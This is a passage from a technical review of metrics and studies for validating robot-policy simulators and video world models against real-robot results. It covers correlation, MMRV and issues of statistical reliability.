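| C | 55% | 25% | 63% |
| D | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Simulator X's scores differ from the robot's by 26 points on average, and Simulator Y's by 5. But X ranks all four policies in the right order, while Y ranks the best one, A, third. A team that relied on Y would choose B, which scores 10 points lower than A on the robot.

### Pearson correlation, rank correlation and rank violation

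Pearson correlation is 0.99 for X and 0.95 for Y, so it barely distinguishes a simulator that picks the right policy from one that doesn't. Kadian and colleagues used this measure for their navigation agents.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. For N policies without ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d(i)² / (N × (N² − 1))

where d(i) is the difference between policy i's rank in the simulator and its rank on the robot. X scores 1 and Y scores 0.4.

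Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found fault with both. Pearson correlation marks down a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, and it can swing widely when the policies are about equally good. Rank correlation treats a swap of two nearly equal policies as seriously as a swap of a good one and a bad one. Their alternative, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), weights each mistake by its size on the robot:

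violation(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| × 1[(S(i) < S(j)) ≠ (R(i) < R(j))]

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ over i of max over j of violation(i, j)

R is the score on the robot and S the score in the simulator. The term 1[…] equals 1 if R and S rank the two policies differently, and 0 otherwise. Y misorders A and B, whose robot scores differ by 10 points, and A and C, whose robot scores differ by 15. The worst violations are therefore 15 points for A, 10 for B, 15 for C and 0 for D, and their mean gives an MMRV of 0.10. X has an MMRV of 0.

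A low MMRV is good, but what counts as low depends on the policies, because the measure cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst policies' scores on the robot. Even a useless simulator in which every policy fails would score only 0.19 here, because a tie counts only against the weaker policy.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues devised the measure to check SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy two common robot arm set-ups. The policies learn from recordings of real robots, and researchers use the simulator only to test them. Li and colleagues compared results in the simulator and on the robot in more than 1,500 paired runs across eight families of tasks.

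To match the robots' movements, the team replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. With the real controllers' settings, the simulated gripper had missed a can that the real one picked up. To match the images, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, and copied colours from photographs onto the objects and the arm.

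On three kinds of task with a Google robot, SIMPLER's scores for six policies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the real robot's scores and an average MMRV, where lower is better, of 0.06. A common shortcut, which compares the policies' prediction errors on recordings held back from training, had a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38. A version of SIMPLER that averaged over randomised scenes instead of copying the real one had a correlation of 0.78 and an MMRV of 0.14.

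The simulator predicted real scores less well when its control was less accurate. For picking up a can, the MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.070 with one set of less accurate joint settings and to 0.100 with another. Matching the simulated images to the real ones helped only when the match was complete. On drawer tasks, full matching lowered the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.050, while matching the background and the drawer but not the arm raised it to 0.142. The drawer test had only three policies, and five of its seven settings gave exactly 0.087, so one pair of policies swapping ranks may explain much of the difference. Changes to mass and friction moved success rates by up to 15%, but simulated and real scores still agreed strongly, at least for the mostly rigid objects in these tasks.

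The most convincing result is that the simulator predicted which of two policies would be more affected by a change to the real robot's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm than RT-1-X. When researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

### PolaRiS

A pasted background works only if the camera stands still, but most recent general-purpose policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, instead rebuilds the whole scene in 3D. A user films a room for two to five minutes. Software then rebuilds the room's appearance by Gaussian splatting and extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine, and a generative model makes the movable objects from photographs. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

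The team compared five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Each model did 20 real runs in each of six scenes, 600 in all, and the whole project used over 93,000 simulated runs. People scored the real runs and software scored the simulated ones, on the same scale of partial progress. The average Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.83, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81, computed without resampling the runs. LIBERO, the older benchmark, predicted real scores poorly because nearly all the models succeeded 90% to 95% of the time there, although their real scores ranged from poor to good.

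PolaRiS trained each model a little further before the simulated tests, with one tenth of the training data coming from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real scores was too low to rank the models.

An earlier version of the paper, *PolaRiS* (2025), reports a test of one model under two conditions. With real images and simulated movement, the model's performance did not drop. With simulated images and real movement, it dropped by about 25% across three tasks. The images were the main obstacle, even though the splatted scenes look convincing to a person.

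After the extra training, splatted scenes gave the best agreement between simulated and real scores, though scenes without textures also did fairly well. Extra demonstrations from unrelated scenes helped about as much as those from the test scenes. A few hundred training steps were enough to improve agreement, but too many lowered it again. Randomly changing mass and friction by 20% and the controller settings by 10% left the correlation at 0.76 or higher.

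### REALM and soft objects

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, tested three vision-language-action models without training them on simulated data. The simulator copies DROID, a widely used arm and camera set-up that PolaRiS also uses. The team rebuilt the real controller in Isaac Sim and fitted the friction and motor inertia of each of the seven joints (14 values) to three recorded movements.

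They did not alter the rendered images. To justify this, they compared which parts of the image one model attended to in real and simulated images of the same movement, and found a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. This is a weaker check than the PolaRiS experiment, which measured success directly.

The validation covered seven tasks and five kinds of change to the scene, in nearly 800 pairs of runs. Sedlacek and colleagues report a strong correlation, with a p-value below 0.001. That is strong evidence that the scores are related, but it gives little indication of how reliably the simulator would rank two similar models.

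Rigid objects are the easy case for a physics engine. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, had robots pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip and push a T-shaped block. They modelled each object as points joined by springs and fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling it. For the images, they scanned the scene with a phone and fitted a formula that converts the phone's colours to those of the robot's cameras. Four types of policy, saved at several stages of training, learned only from real demonstrations. These are the Pearson correlations, with MMRV in brackets:

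| Simulator | Plush toy | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.17) | 0.92 (0.11) |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.35) |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.10) |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | Not possible | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.20) |

Fitted physics mattered most for the toy and made no real difference for the rigid block, while colour mattered in every task. MMRV can also mislead. On the rope task, IsaacLab has a far worse correlation than the version without colour correction, but a better MMRV. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly every policy failed at that task in IsaacLab, which left fewer ranking mistakes to count. Several of the team worked at SceniX, the simulation company that World Labs later bought.

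### The same models in three simulators

Each of those teams tested its own simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, SIMPLER, REALM and VLA-Arena. The study ran five vision-language-action models on nine table-top tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones on a DROID robot. It varied the lighting and image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. The figures are averages over these four kinds of change, except for SIMPLER's, which cover only the first three because it has no tests with new objects.

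| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, models trained further in it | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

REALM also came closest to reproducing the models' weaknesses. On the robot, new objects lowered scores the most, followed by moved objects. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena moved objects lowered scores more than new ones did.

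REALM considers whether small differences between simulated and real objects could explain its results. In one task, replacing a banana with each of five other foods changed the models' success rates but not their ranking. This supports the paper's view that the simulator as a whole matters more than the exact object, though only for one task.

The amount of further training also mattered. The researchers gave the models 5, 10 or 20 simulated demonstrations per task. Ten gave the best agreement. With 20, the models' weaknesses matched the real ones less well than with no further training, probably because the models had started to memorise the simulated tasks.

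### Video models as test beds

Some teams replace both the renderer and the physics engine with a learned video model, a neural network that takes the current camera image and the policy's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. This approach is attractive because a new test needs little more than a starting image. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the goal as agreement with real outcomes, especially in how policies rank, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that researchers check this agreement with Pearson correlation and MMRV.

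Papers often report high agreement between simulated and real scores. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, from 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies with 90 sessions each.

The last result is of limited use because the video model received the first image and the full sequence of actions from each session, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. If those actions came from real runs, as the matched sessions suggest, a team would have to run a new policy on a robot before testing it this way. The actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that missed its target often reaches for it again.

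Video models go wrong mainly when the robot touches something. A slightly late or weak grip can change the outcome completely, as *PlayWorld* points out, but it changes only a few pixels. In *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes were usually stable until contact, when the object might break apart or change shape. GPT-4o, used as the judge, also made mistakes, sometimes giving top marks to videos in which almost nothing had moved.

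A more damaging error is a convincing video of a success that never happened. *ProWorld* calls this interaction hallucination and gives the example of a missed grasp that the model turns into a successful lift. Such errors favour weak policies, because a policy that rarely misses gives the model few failures to cover up. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this against a physics simulator. The line that best fitted the baseline models' scores was

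score in the video model = 0.919 × true score + 0.087

A policy that truly succeeded 10% of the time would therefore score about 18%, and one that succeeded 80% of the time about 82%. Both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they were on the robot. *ProWorld* addressed this by adding failed interactions from a physics simulator to the training data. *DreamTrue* used its own further training to cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but the error was measured against a simulator, so the result is not direct evidence about robots.

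*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), whose model also scored policies slightly too high, argues that this bias does not matter for ranking. If one policy does much better than another in the video model, it will probably do better on the robot. *DreamTrue*'s line supports this, since it rises steadily and keeps policies in order, but it also shrinks the gaps between their scores, which makes similar policies harder to compare.

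How well a video model predicts real scores also depends on who tests it and in what setting. In Ctrl-World's own validation, with three policies and seven tasks, the MMRV was no more than 0.02. When Jain and colleagues ran their five policies in it, the MMRV was 0.23, and objects often changed unrealistically on contact. They suggest that video models do better in narrower settings. Sedlacek and colleagues add that testers cannot set an object's mass or the lighting exactly in a video model, which they need to do to test for specific weaknesses.

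### How the choice of policies affects the correlation

The correlation between a simulator's scores and a robot's scores depends on which policies a team includes. In the invented example, Simulator Y's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the robot's. Without policy D, the correlation over the other three policies would be −0.50. Almost all the apparent agreement comes from D, a policy so bad that any simulator could give it a low score.

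Studies that compare simulator and robot scores often include partly trained policies. SIMPLER tested six policies, including one saved at the very start of its training. PolaRiS tested five, including an early version of another model, and Zhang and colleagues tested policies from several stages of training. Including them is useful because developers need to decide when to stop training. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. High correlations are good evidence that a simulator can help developers make this decision, but weaker evidence that it can help them choose between two good policies.

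A second problem is the small number of policies. For a correlation of 0.83 over five policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. PolaRiS's resampling accounts for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of policies. A random ranking of five policies would reach REALM's average rank correlation of 0.70 about 12% of the time. REALM's figure is an average over four kinds of change, which makes pure luck less likely, but all four results come from the same five models.

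*H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task and pools all 16 combinations of method and task, because statistics based on four ranks are unstable. However, Viola (2026) points out in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that a simulator can have a high pooled correlation just by capturing which tasks are easy and which are hard, even if its scores don't distinguish between any two policies.

Real scores are also uncertain. The 2026 comparison of three simulators ran each model five times on each of nine tasks for each kind of change, or about 45 runs per kind of change. For a model that succeeds half the time, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even the ranking of two similar models from real scores could be wrong.

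### Tuned simulators and retrained policies

Kadian and colleagues' tuned coefficient showed the risk of adjusting a simulator and then scoring it on the same policies. SIMPLER partly avoids this risk because Li and colleagues fitted its controls to recorded movements instead of success rates. Even so, later tests by others found much lower agreement with real robots than the original test did. The 2026 comparison found an average correlation of 0.40, and Viola calculated 0.45 against real trials from a separate project, AutoEval. Neither test exactly repeated the original, and Jain and colleagues also consider SIMPLER unreliable for recent models, so newer policies may explain part of the drop.

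The same doubt applies to the further training in REALM. The researchers found that ten demonstrations worked best by checking the results against their robot scores, so some of the rise from 0.70 to 0.875 may come from that choice. A fair test would fix the number of demonstrations and then apply it to new models.

When the policies are trained on simulated data, the policy in the simulator is no longer the one on the robot, and its simulated score depends partly on how easily it adapts to simulated images. The weakest result in PolaRiS is consistent with this problem. One model, built on PaliGemma, did much worse in the simulator than the others relative to its real scores, and Jain and colleagues suspect that it lacked earlier training on robot data.

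Jain and colleagues reply that the two policies need not be identical as long as the same fixed procedure turns one into the other. They also kept the training scenes and tasks separate from the test ones, so the extra data could not teach the test tasks directly. The 2026 comparison took its demonstrations from the test tasks, which is harder to defend. Its researchers call this step calibration and note that some models became worse at stacking cubes after it. The training therefore did not raise every score, but a change in ability in either direction still affects what the simulator measures. The results from REALM without further training, and from Zhang and colleagues, do not have this problem.

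### What a wrong choice could cost

Viola asks how much success a team could lose by picking the simulator's favourite policy for each task. For N policies, a simulator with a single top-scoring policy on each task can cost at most

largest loss = N × MMRV / 2

For Simulator Y, this gives 4 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.20, or 20 points, while the actual loss was 10 points. The general bound for a Pearson correlation of 0.95 over four policies is about 45 points. A correlation provides no guarantee unless 1 − r² is below roughly 2.92/N, so with 15 policies even 0.9 is too low.

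Viola applied the bounds to eleven papers on testing robot policies. None of the papers' 51 correlations guaranteed choosing a policy within 5 points of the best, and only 7 of their 48 MMRVs did. These are worst cases, as Viola says, and they cover simulators far more misleading than any that people build. Choosing a policy for each task using SIMPLER's matched images would have lost only 1.7 points on average. Against AutoEval's trials, the loss would have been 41.5 points, although SIMPLER still identified the policy that was best overall.

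MMRV alone is not enough to choose one policy for all tasks. A simulator can rank the policies correctly on every task but exaggerate the differences on one of them, so the policy with the highest average in the simulator may not have the highest average on the robot. Viola therefore recommends that researchers publish every policy's score on every task, in the simulator and on the robot, along with the number of trials.

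An imperfect simulator can be used to pick out the few most promising policies, so that only those are tested on a robot. Viola estimates that this would have saved between 21% and 100% of the robot trials in seven of eight published validations, and none in the eighth, which compared SIMPLER with AutoEval. The estimate treats the published success rates as exact. Four of the real experiments report the number of trials behind each rate, and all four had too few to guarantee choosing a policy within 5 percentage points of the best, even with a perfect simulator.
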